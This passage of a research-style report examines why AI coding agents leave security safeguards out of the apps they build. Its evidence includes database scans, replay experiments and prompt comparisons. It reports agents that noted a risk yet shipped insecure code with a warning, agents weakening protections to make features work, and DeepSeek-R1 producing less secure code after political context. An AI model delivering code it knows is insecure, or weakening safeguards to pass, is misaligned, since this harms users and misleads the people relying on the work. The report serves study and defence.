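    for select using (owner = auth.uid());
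```

The first statement turns on row-level security, after which the database returns no rows to visitors unless a rule allows it. The second adds a rule that lets users read the notes they own. `auth.uid()` is the logged-in user's ID and is empty for everyone else.

If an agent leaves out only the second statement, nobody can read any notes, and the person who asked for the app will notice immediately. If it leaves out both and the table is reachable from the browser, the app works normally, but strangers can read every note. An agent could also write the rule as `using (true)`, which gives everyone access. That is an error of commission, but a scanner gets the same rows as if both statements were missing.

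Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the security company SentinelOne, advises against letting users access the database at all. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that this can be done correctly, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

A scan without a login also misses a lot. *Free Supabase security probe*, a page from RowShield, which sells such scans, explains that an outside probe can't read the rules or tell whether they restrict writing. Testing write access would mean changing a stranger's data. A rule that admitted every logged-in user would block the scanner but still let Ana read Ben's note. An empty reply is also ambiguous, because a table with no rows looks the same from outside as one whose rules hide every row.

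### The first scan of Lovable apps

CVE-2025-48757, the public vulnerability record on Lovable's databases, began with one site. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn pages into personal websites. Albergotti reports that Palmer could see the email addresses of the roughly 500 people who had used it, because its Supabase database had the wrong settings. Palmer alerted Lovable's chief executive and says the company replied that there was no issue.

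The following day, Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's website and found that 170 (10.3%) let anyone read information about users. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for AI services, which an attacker could use to run up charges on someone else's account.

The 10.3% is a share of all the featured apps, including any without a database, so the rate among apps with a database must be at least that high. In a later and larger collection of Lovable projects, only 22% used Supabase. If that had also been true of the featured apps, about 357 of them would have had a Supabase database, and the 170 apps counted in the 10.3% would be 48% of those. Featured apps probably used databases more often than that, so the real rate was likely between 10.3% and 48%.

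According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers without an account could both read and write to the sites' tables. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a security company's page about the flaw, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, but this doesn't contradict the finding that strangers could read the data.

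The entry is labelled CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). Some of the 170 apps may have had no access rules at all, which would better fit CWE-862 (missing authorization). Anyone searching the catalogue for missing safeguards under CWE-862 would not find one of the best-known cases.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan that ran before an app was published. According to Albergotti, Palmer's report said the scan checked only whether access controls were turned on. An app with row-level security turned on and a `using (true)` rule would have passed.

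The number of exposed apps is also a poor measure of how much each one exposes. According to a social media post on Intruder's page, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million tokens, which are secret strings that programs use to log in. A count of apps would give Moltbook the same weight as Linkable with its 500 email addresses.

### Apps with no login at all

In 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess looked for apps that anyone could open without logging in. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several of the apps itself. One showed a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, and another showed internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

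Accounts of the research disagree about whether all 5,000 exposed sensitive data. PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarises WIRED's report, describes more than 5,000 apps with essentially no authentication, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. By that count, about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets appeared to expose sensitive data, compared with about 1.3% if all 5,000 did. Neither percentage is an omission rate, because most of the 380,000 may be ordinary public websites that need no login.

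RedAccess said that some of the tools made new apps public by default. The companies replied that public apps are not in themselves a flaw. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change this with one click. A spokesperson for Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable said it had not received the addresses it needed to check the claims.

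The replies are plausible for some apps. One of the exposed apps held a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium, including their hotel and dinner reservations. The couple may have wanted a link they could open on any phone, or they may not have known that strangers could open it too. The page doesn't show which. The hospital app that RedAccess found, which contained summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, is much less likely to have been made public on purpose.

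### Scans of sites that use Supabase

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) shows how much a result depends on what the scanner counts. The company, which sells security tools, scanned 1,072 sites that used Supabase and were built with Lovable, V0, Bolt.new, Replit or Windsurf. It found at least one flaw of any kind in 98% of the sites, but a critical flaw in only 173 (16%). The average of 5.9 flaws per site equals the figure from the audit of 200 open-source apps, but that audit counted only faults its reviewers considered exploitable, whereas about half of Symbiotic's 6,185 findings were low-severity or purely informational.

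A much larger scan followed in September 2026, when the security company UpGuard published "Everything Everywhere". Abbi Labs, which sells a similar scanner, summarises the method in *Is your Lovable, Bolt or Cursor app leaking keys or data?*. UpGuard found about 300,000 websites that use Supabase through BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technology behind websites, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's public data on sites that Chrome users visit. It then used each site's public key to request a table named "users".

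UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, about 5.4% of the sites it checked. Of these, 9,104 (56%) contained personal data, or about 3% of all the sites. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* that some of the affected services held messages and payment information.

Checking only for a table named "users" probably made the count too low. If the notes app left its table of notes open but had no "users" table, the scan would miss it. The scan would also miss an open "profiles" table, which is where many Supabase apps keep usernames and pictures, according to Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026). The sources UpGuard used also favour sites with some traffic, so a small app visited only by its maker's friends was less likely to be in the sample.

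UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents for the exposed databases, according to Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Antipov goes further in a headline, writing that an AI built the app and forgot to close the database. The numbers alone can't support either claim, because human programmers also use Supabase and UpGuard's sample was not limited to AI-built sites. To show that AI was the cause, a scan would have to separate sites by how they were built and find more open databases among the AI-built ones. Researchers can identify sites built with some tools, such as Lovable, which leaves its name in a page's metadata, but it is harder to identify an app that someone built with a coding agent on their own computer.

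### Thirty-four thousand Lovable projects

The most detailed figures for a single tool come from Crissy Field, a Hamburg security company that worked with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. The newspaper reported the results on November 3, 2026. Crissy Field searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). It examined the 34,545 that stored their data with Supabase.

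Of those projects, 24,664 sent database records to the browser on the first visit, without a login. In 7,403 cases the records included email addresses, spread over 10,560 tables. The researchers also used the public keys to make further read-only requests. They didn't download whole databases, so the exposed collections may be larger than the counts suggest.

Some of the data the researchers found was clearly private. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. Elsewhere, they found over 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails a company had sent to its customers.

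The four counts allow several different percentages:

| Projects counted | Share of all 159,041 projects | Share of the 34,545 with Supabase | Share of the 24,664 that sent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent records without a login (24,664) | 16% | 71% | |
| Records included email addresses (7,403) | 5% | 21% | 30% |

The shares in the first column are hard to interpret because Crissy Field did not examine the other 124,496 projects. Some of them may keep private data in another database that is just as open.

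The 71% is a poor measure of missing protection. A restaurant's site has to fetch its menu before any visitor logs in, and a shop's site has to fetch its products. If those records are in Supabase, the site is counted among the 24,664 even when its access rules are correct. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) reports the 24,664 as apps with open databases, out of 159,041 reviewed. Both the description and the denominator are wrong.

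The figure can also leave out apps that lack protection. The first page of the notes app is a login form, which needs no records from the database, so the first visit would not reveal a problem even if every note were open to anyone with the public key. The true share of projects with open private data could therefore be higher or lower than 71%.

Email addresses are a better sign that something private is exposed, so the 21% is a closer measure of private data exposure. It still has errors in both directions. Crissy Field warns against reading the 30% as a confirmed leak rate because some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. But a table of passport numbers or private chats would not be counted if it contained no email address.

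Even an exposed email address that should be private doesn't prove that row-level security is missing. Abbi Labs points out that row-level security rules control which rows a visitor may read but don't hide columns within a row. For example, the notes app might let everyone see its users' names and pictures, but store email addresses in the same table. Even if the page requests only names and pictures, a visitor can request the email addresses too. The rule works as intended by letting everyone read these rows, but the app lacks a separate, private table for the addresses.

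Crissy Field has not published which mistakes it found in the access rules, because it doesn't want to give attackers instructions. How many of the 7,403 projects had no rules and how many had rules that were too broad is therefore unclear. In 2025, Lovable's publishing scan already checked whether access controls were on, so rules that were too broad may account for much of the exposure. Some owners may also have ignored a warning.

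*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the same research found about 4,000 apps that leaked passport scans and private messages, which matches none of the four counts. A narrower definition of private data might explain the difference, and the figure would then be 12% of the projects with Supabase, but it is of little use without that definition.

Lovable called the exposure an industry-wide problem. It also tells users in its documentation that they must ensure their app meets the security requirements of its purpose. UpGuard's results give some support to the claim that the problem is industry-wide, since its sample was not limited to Lovable. They don't show whether Lovable's apps are better or worse than others.

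### Why the rates differ so much

| Scan | Sites scanned | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 featured Lovable apps | Anyone could read users' information | 10% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built sites with Supabase | Any flaw | 98% |
| | | A critical flaw | 16% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites with Supabase | A readable table | 5% |
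| | | A readable database with personal data | 3% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects with Supabase | Records sent without a login | 71% |
| | | Email addresses in the records | 21% |

UpGuard and Crissy Field used different methods, so their figures of 3% and 21% don't show that Lovable's apps are seven times as likely to expose people's data. UpGuard requested one table by name, while Crissy Field started from whatever tables each page used. Crissy Field would probably have found more even if both had scanned the same sites. The comparison would be meaningful only if one team applied one method to both groups.

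The rise from 10% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 doesn't show that Lovable's apps became less safe, because the two scans counted differently. Palmer and Low divided by all the featured apps, while Crissy Field divided only by projects with Supabase and also counted some addresses that were meant to be public.

In a smaller scan in May 2026, Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found a higher rate, with almost half of the Supabase databases open, according to Cornelißen. That is close to the upper end of the range for the 2025 apps, though the definition of "open" may differ here too.

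None of the samples represents AI-built apps in general. Lovable chose the apps it featured, Common Crawl mostly finds pages that other pages link to, and Crissy Field says its selection is not representative. The samples are also small compared with the number of apps being made. According to a customer story published by Supabase, people create a million Lovable projects every week, so a sample of 159,041 is little more than one day's worth. Many of those projects never go online, and some never hold anyone's data. Exposure matters most in projects with real users, but it's hard to distinguish a busy site from an abandoned test with a scan.

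All of these sources except Handelsblatt's newsroom had something to gain from a high number. Palmer worked for a competitor, and the others sell security products or services. That is a reason to look closely at how each source chose its headline figure, but not to dismiss the counts, which rest on actual database responses.

### Supabase's new default

Abbi Labs reports that on October 30, 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables available by default through its Data API, which turns browser requests into database queries. Existing tables keep their access, so the change did not protect the apps that UpGuard and Crissy Field had found.

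For new tables, the change makes it much easier to notice when an agent hasn't considered access. Previously, if an agent created the table of notes without considering access, the app worked for everyone, including strangers. Now the same oversight prevents the browser from fetching any notes, so the person trying the app sees an empty page and asks the agent to fix it.

The agent can then fix the bug by opening the table and adding a rule that lets users read only their own notes. It can also open the table and leave row-level security off, which fixes the empty page without protecting the notes. In the audit of 200 open-source apps, about 8% of the vulnerabilities came from fixes that got a feature working by weakening a protection. Agents could also learn to open every new table routinely, in which case the new default would achieve little.

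Scans before and after the October 30 change could show how much of the exposure came from the old default. Crissy Field's data end in September 2026 and UpGuard published its results that month, so both predate the change. Repeating either scan on all current sites would show only a small effect at first, since most tables would still be old. The fair comparison is between apps that first went online shortly before October 30 and those that did so shortly after. An outsider can't see when a table was created, but the date a site first appears in a web archive gives a rough estimate. Supabase could make the comparison far more accurately with its own records.

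The numbers needed are modest. If 21% of the earlier apps exposed email addresses, about 640 apps in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The harder problem is that other things change at the same time, such as the AI models and Lovable's own security checks. Researchers could allow for this with a comparison group of AI-built apps on another hosted database whose defaults stayed the same. If *s* is the share of apps with open data on Supabase and *c* is the share in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the new default is

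(*s* after − *s* before) − (*c* after − *c* before).

If the share on Supabase fell from 21% to 12% while the comparison group's share fell from 20% to 17%, the estimate would be a drop of six percentage points, because three points of the nine-point drop would probably have happened anyway.

Such a scan could also help to show why tables are exposed. Before the change, a readable table could mean that nobody had thought about access or that someone had written too broad a rule, and the two looked the same from outside. A new table is readable only if a person or an agent has opened it. If exposure falls sharply among new apps, forgetting about access was probably the main cause. If it hardly falls, agents are opening tables without restricting who can read them, and a safer default won't be enough.

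## Experiments that change the prompt, the model or the tool

Audits and scans can show that a safeguard is missing but seldom why. In an experiment, researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing, such as the model or the wording of the request, and building the same software again.

### Three possible explanations

Suppose an agent builds the notes app without a limit on login attempts. The model may not have learned that a login needs one, or it may have learned this but fail to apply it while building. Or something may steer it away from adding the limit, such as an instruction to keep the app simple or training that rewarded only the requested functions.

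| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the safeguard | It can't explain the safeguard or notice its absence. Reference material helps, but a general reminder doesn't. |
| The model knows the safeguard but doesn't apply it | It can explain the safeguard and find the gap when asked. A reminder with no technical content is enough. |
| Something steers the model away | Certain instructions or kinds of training make omissions more common, and removing them helps. |

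Different explanations may hold for different safeguards. The last two explanations are hard to separate, because a reminder could work by outweighing whatever steers the model away from the safeguard.

### What models know when asked

*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models' knowledge of secure coding directly, using 6,382 questions with fixed answers based on 456 rules from two sets of guidelines. The models averaged between 94% and 97% on the rules from OWASP, which mostly concern web applications.

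The same models did much worse when they had to write code. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced working, secure code for 60.5% of CWEval's tasks and 34.2% of BaxBench's. Comparing these figures with the quiz scores exaggerates how often models fail to apply security knowledge, since guessing earns points on a quiz and much of the code failed simply because it didn't work. Individual cases are better evidence. One model trained specifically for security put a user's text into a web page without escaping it, although it could explain why escaping is necessary. Unlike a quiz question, a request for a notes app doesn't name the security practice, so the model has to include it unprompted.

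Models can also find many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) asked five models to review programs they had written for vulnerabilities, all with flaws that a mathematical tool had proved. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs. However, every program was faulty, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The models are also older, and most of the flaws concerned arithmetic and memory in C programs. In a related test, an instruction to follow security best practices lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, so a reminder evidently doesn't always prevent flaws that models can recognise.

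*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) compared reminding models to write secure code with giving them reference material. Two models wrote Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data or checking a server's certificate. In one condition, the prompt told the model to write secure, modern code. In others, a search tool added passages from documentation, guidance and code examples.

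| Model | Programs that misused a security function | Change with the reminder | Change with reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6% | −18.9 points | −22.4 to −31.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5% | −5.2 points | −7.9 to −32.7 points |

The reminder gave GPT-5.5 most of the benefit of the reference material, so it probably knew much of what it had failed to apply. Llama, an older model, gained little from the reminder but a lot from the better search methods, which suggests that it lacked the information or couldn't recall it without help. These results suggest that lack of knowledge matters less as models improve, although the tasks only test whether a model uses security functions correctly, not whether it thinks of adding a safeguard to an app.

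### Replaying 70 past vulnerabilities

The most informative experiment on real projects comes from Deng and colleagues, who had already sorted the vulnerabilities from their audit into eight failure modes. They repeated some of the original coding tasks to see whether the same faults came back:

1. They drew 70 vulnerabilities at random from seven of the failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. They considered only cases where they could recover the earlier code, reconstruct the task and clearly judge the result.
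2. They restored each project to its state before the fault, either by going back one commit or by removing only the faulty change.
3. They asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the security problem.
4. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability had returned.

The baseline setting used GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven settings changed one thing. The agent attempted each task three times in each of the eight settings, making 1,680 runs in total. The table shows how often the vulnerability returned.

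| Setting | All 70 vulnerabilities | The 22 involving hidden security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Security skill, a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
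| Request to review the changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% |

The last column, on rules that the request doesn't spell out, is the most relevant to missing safeguards, though it includes some errors of commission.

Asking for production-ready code reduced the hidden-rule failures from 16 of 66 runs to 4. The phrase contains no information about security, so in most of these cases the model must already have known how to avoid the fault. The security skill does contain such information but did no better. Both results suggest that the model knows the rule but doesn't apply it.

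The phrase also indicates what the code is for. Given only a short request, the agent may have treated the task as a prototype and left out protections that a prototype doesn't need. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a few words made such a difference.

The 66 runs are three attempts at each of 22 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so the drop from 16 to 4 is less certain than it looks. The drop across all 70 vulnerabilities, from 54 of 210 runs to 23, is more reliable. In 22% of the combinations of task and setting, three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome, so someone who builds an app once with each prompt can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

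The comparison of models gives limited support to the idea that models lack knowledge. The middle model did much better than the weakest, which may reflect better knowledge or better programming in general. But the strongest did no better overall than the middle one, so a more capable model didn't fix whatever caused the remaining failures.

Asking the agent to review its changes made no difference to whether it followed hidden security rules. Blain and Noiseux's models found most of the flaws in their own code when they reviewed it, but they had been told to look for vulnerabilities. Without that instruction, an agent may check only whether the new feature works.

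Deng and colleagues also read the agents' records of their work in the 434 runs where the vulnerability returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent noted the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. The agent therefore knew about the risk in those runs. In the other 344, it's unclear whether the agent knew, because agents don't necessarily write down everything they know. A vibe coder who doesn't read the code may never see a warning.

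These percentages are not general omission rates, and they probably overstate how often agents fail at ordinary tasks, because all 70 tasks had already gone wrong once. For example, if agents forget the ownership check in 5 of 100 notes apps, a researcher might replay only those five and see the fault return in a quarter of the replays. The researcher learns little about the other 95 apps from that result.

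The rates also leave out other faults. A run counted as a success if the code did not contain the original vulnerability, even if the agent omitted a different safeguard. A setting that only replaced one omission with another would therefore look like an improvement. The comparisons between settings are still useful because every setting was tested on the same tasks.

### Asking for security more explicitly

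Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, tested how much guidance a tool needs before it protects a login. They used Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, the last with two different Claude models, and had each build a small web app with registration, login and a private page. They used four kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt described the pages and asked for simple, production-ready code.
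- The secure prompt was the same but asked for a "secure" system.
- The standards prompt added a summary of login guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which included a limit on failed attempts.
- The review prompt returned the tool's code with the same guidance and asked it to list what was complete, partial or missing, then fill the gaps.

With the basic prompt, the tools often left out rate limiting, and asking for a "secure" system did not reliably add it. The results for account lockout, a related safeguard that blocks an account after too many failed logins, show the pattern clearly:

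| Prompt | Apps with account lockout |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0 of 5 |
| Secure | 1 of 5 |
| Standards | 4 of 5 |
| Review against the standards | 5 of 5 |

The tools could already build the protection. But the standards prompt named a safeguard that had previously gone unmentioned, so its result shows only that the tools can follow the guidance, not whether they would add the safeguard without being told. The summary didn't name CSRF protection, yet three of the five apps had it with the standards prompt, compared with one with the basic and secure prompts. Guidance about some safeguards may lead a model to add others, though five apps are too few to be sure.

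In the replay experiment, the review prompt worked much better than the request to review changes, probably because it gave the agent a list to check against. Such a list provides an outside expectation of what the software should contain, which tests and scanners lack. It doesn't solve every problem, and Tenzai likewise reported that security instructions and self-review fixed many problems but not all.

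The five basic apps also give a reason not to rely on the phrase "production-ready". Their prompt contained it, yet none had account lockout. Ong and Vikati's agents had to configure their app for production, and they added no login limits either. The phrase may help with many protections but not with limits on login attempts. Singh and colleagues' prompt also asked the tools to "keep it simple", which may have reduced the phrase's benefit.

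Infinum had its model build three apps, with more guidance each time. The first was the project tracker with no ownership checks, built from a prompt that didn't mention security. For the second, a site for sharing files and links, the prompt said that every feature must be secure but named no specific defences. Gemini Pro added rate limiting to the login, uploads and other sensitive routes. However, the app accepted whatever file type the browser reported, so an attacker could upload a program labelled as a PDF. Its server would also fetch any address a user entered for a link preview.

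For the third app, a catalogue for collectors, Infinum told the model to follow OWASP's testing guide and to review all its code a second time. Infinum judged that the access control was well made. Registration and login had rate limits, but the routes for creating posts, banning users and deleting users did not. The app also exported users' text to spreadsheets without sanitizing it, so a malicious entry could run a program when someone opened the file and accepted the warnings.

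The three apps differed in more than the amount of security guidance, which Infinum describes as the only variable. They had different functions, and the third used a different programming language and needed manual repairs. Infinum also built each app only once. The improvement fits the other evidence, but this test can't show how much of it came from the prompts.

### The same apps with and without a security paragraph

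Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, ran a much better controlled comparison. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web apps twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, including password hashing, CSRF protection, ownership checks, secure cookies and security headers. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 apps.

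The average number of findings per app fell from 20.1 to 13.5. After adjusting for the tool, language and complexity of the app, the reduction was 35% and was similar for both tools. Most of the reduction was in findings about security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. Serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54. But scanners are poor at detecting missing ownership checks, so we can't tell much from the 35% about whether the paragraph kept Ana out of Ben's notes.

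*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), an earlier and smaller comparison, included manual tests for such faults. Claude Code built six apps with and without a similar list of requirements. The versions built without the list had 51 confirmed faults, and those built with it had 24. All 13 faults rated high or critical were in the versions built without the list, including an administrator's log that anyone could read. Each version was built only once, and one person judged all the faults, so the exact difference means little.

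Security hints barely helped agents in SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, but those agents already had a general security reminder and were changing large existing projects. A security paragraph is probably more useful when an agent is starting an app and still has to choose its settings. Hints have also helped more on other tasks. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), naming the weaknesses that the tests would check raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure code from 56.1% to 68.6%.

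Asking for safeguards can also make an agent add ones the app doesn't need. Andročec's larger study included Node.js apps with no users or accounts. Of 38 such apps, 17 included a package for logins or sessions when built from the plain prompt, compared with 36 when the prompt had the security paragraph. The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the apps relied on, and some of these introduced known vulnerabilities.

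Adding safeguards can break the requested functions. Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and improve its own code. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. As a result, slightly fewer programs were both working and secure than before. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model given descriptions of relevant weaknesses wrote code that blocked dangerous characters in a browser's language setting but also rejected valid settings that listed more than one language. A test that counts only added safeguards would score such changes as improvements.

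### Instructions that may discourage safeguards

In the replay experiment, the detailed technical request raised the rate of returning vulnerabilities from 25.7% to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that the details made agents follow the request more literally and rely less on their own judgement about security.

A detailed request for the notes app might be "Add a route at `/notes/<number>/print` that loads the note by its number and returns it as a plain page." This looks like a complete list of steps, but it omits checking that the note belongs to the user. A request for "a way to print my notes" leaves the steps to the agent, which may include the check.

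Another possible explanation is that some of the detailed requests described an insecure design and the agent followed it. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand, partly because an agent may follow an insecure specification too literally. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the detailed requests with one added sentence inviting the agent to include any protections the feature needs. If the faults became much rarer, the agents had probably taken the list of steps as complete.

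The makers of coding tools also give their agents standing instructions that apply to every request. An instruction to add nothing beyond the request could discourage a limit on login attempts in the same way, but this is conjecture. Testing it would require running the same agent with and without that instruction. Asking for a simple app or only the necessary features, as in the prompts by Singh and colleagues and Infinum, might have the same effect, but neither study repeated its prompt without those words.

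### Political context and DeepSeek-R1

Even prompt details unrelated to the programming task can affect security. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a sentence about who the code was for. Without such context, 19% of the responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

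CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each version of the sentence, so the difference is about 20 programs. It tried 121 versions, and an example chosen from so many for its large effect probably overstates the typical effect. But mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Another AI model judged the responses, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also scored.

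In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a whole web app, using a prompt that contained several of these political references. The model built a sign-up form, hashed the passwords and added a panel for managing accounts, but it wrote no authentication, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, and 35% of them hashed passwords badly or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club's site produced less severe flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no figures for the comparison.

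CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have unintentionally linked certain words with bad behaviour, which affected the code. This explanation is a conjecture about one older model, but the results show that a model able to build a protection can leave it out because of irrelevant context.

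### Whether training discourages unrequested checks

Training could also discourage safeguards in a more ordinary way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more likely. *SecureVibe* (2026) uses a version that compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

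Suppose a model writes the notes app's login four times, and two of the attempts cap failed logins. If all four pass the functional tests and receive a reward of 1, none has an advantage, so training does nothing to encourage the cap. But if a test makes many failed logins in quick succession, the caps block it. The two capped attempts then receive 0, the other two receive 1, and training makes caps less likely.

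SecureVibe gives a reward of 0.5 to code that works but fails the security tests, and 1 to code that works and passes them. If the tests check for a cap and allow it to operate, the two capped attempts receive 1 and the others 0.5, so training makes the model more likely to add a cap.

The idea that functional tests have made leading models less likely to add safeguards is conjecture. SecureVibe offers a possible remedy but doesn't test whether functional tests caused the problem. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), where ordinary reinforcement learning lowered one of the scores by 2.0%. The paper attributes this to the lack of an explicit security goal, but the drop is small and the evidence is indirect. Agents also hash passwords without being asked, so training can't have suppressed every unrequested protection.

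A direct test would give the same model prompts that don't mention security, before and after training on functional tests alone, and count the safeguards in the apps it builds. A second copy, trained with security tests as well, would show whether a different reward helps. The count would have to include safeguards that the training tests didn't cover, because *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) found that apparent security gains during reinforcement learning can fail to carry over to unseen tests.

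## Whether human programmers leave out the same things

High omission rates in AI-built apps don't show that AI is the cause, because human programmers might leave out the same safeguards just as often when given the same request. If they do, going back to human programmers wouldn't help. Research on human programmers covers far fewer safeguards, but it includes careful experiments on one of them, password hashing.

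### Students and freelancers storing passwords

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a full working day each to write the registration code for a university social network. The researchers told ten of them to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how usable Java frameworks are, and didn't mention security. Half of each group used Spring, which has an optional password hasher, and the other half used JSF, where they had to write the hashing themselves or find a library.

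None of the ten students without the security instruction hashed the passwords, even though five of them had Spring's hasher available. Seven of the ten with the instruction hashed them, but only four met the researchers' standard for secure storage.

Most students in the first group could explain hashing when an interviewer asked, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain well why students left it out. Many said the task hadn't required it, and one noticed the omission only while filling in the survey afterwards. AI agents can also know a safeguard but not apply it.

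Some students said they would have done better at a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired freelancers for €100 or €200 to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site, and 43 delivered working code. In the job description, the researchers asked 21 of them for secure password storage and didn't mention it to the other 22.

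| First submission | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
| Base64 or reversible encryption | 5 of 21 | 3 of 22 |
| Hashed | 13 of 21 | 4 of 22 |

The first row shows missing protections, and the second shows protections that don't work. The third row overstates how well the freelancers did, because nine of its 17 used methods such as MD5, an outdated function that lets an attacker test guesses very quickly.

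When a freelancer delivered plain-text storage, the researchers, still posing as the client, pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 who got this request, 12 added hashing, three used Base64 and three used reversible encryption. Half of them took about three hours or less. One called it "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more.

Recent agents do better on password hashing. In Ong and Vikati's test, they hashed passwords in all 12 apps without being asked. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compares AI-written code with human answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the human answers scored lowest on password hashing. But many of those answers are old, and the students and freelancers wrote their code in 2017 and 2019 at the latest. Part of the agents' advantage may be that they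 learned from newer advice.

### Programmers with and without an AI assistant

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming problems and analysed five of them. Thirty-three of the participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later agent of the same name). They wrote less secure code than the other 14 on four of the five problems. For example, 36% of them wrote a database query open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Across all five problems, the difference in security was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for experience (p = 0.056).

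Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a smaller effect. They had 58 students write C functions for a shopping list, with or without a Codex-based assistant. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher than the unassisted group's, and the students themselves had written 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's code.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Participants in both experiments also had little chance to forget a safeguard. Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were security-related, and several of the problems asked for the protection itself, such as encrypting a text or refusing to open files outside a certain folder. Most problems took 11 to 14 minutes. The shopping list in the other experiment had no accounts or logins, so it didn't need the notes app's safeguards.

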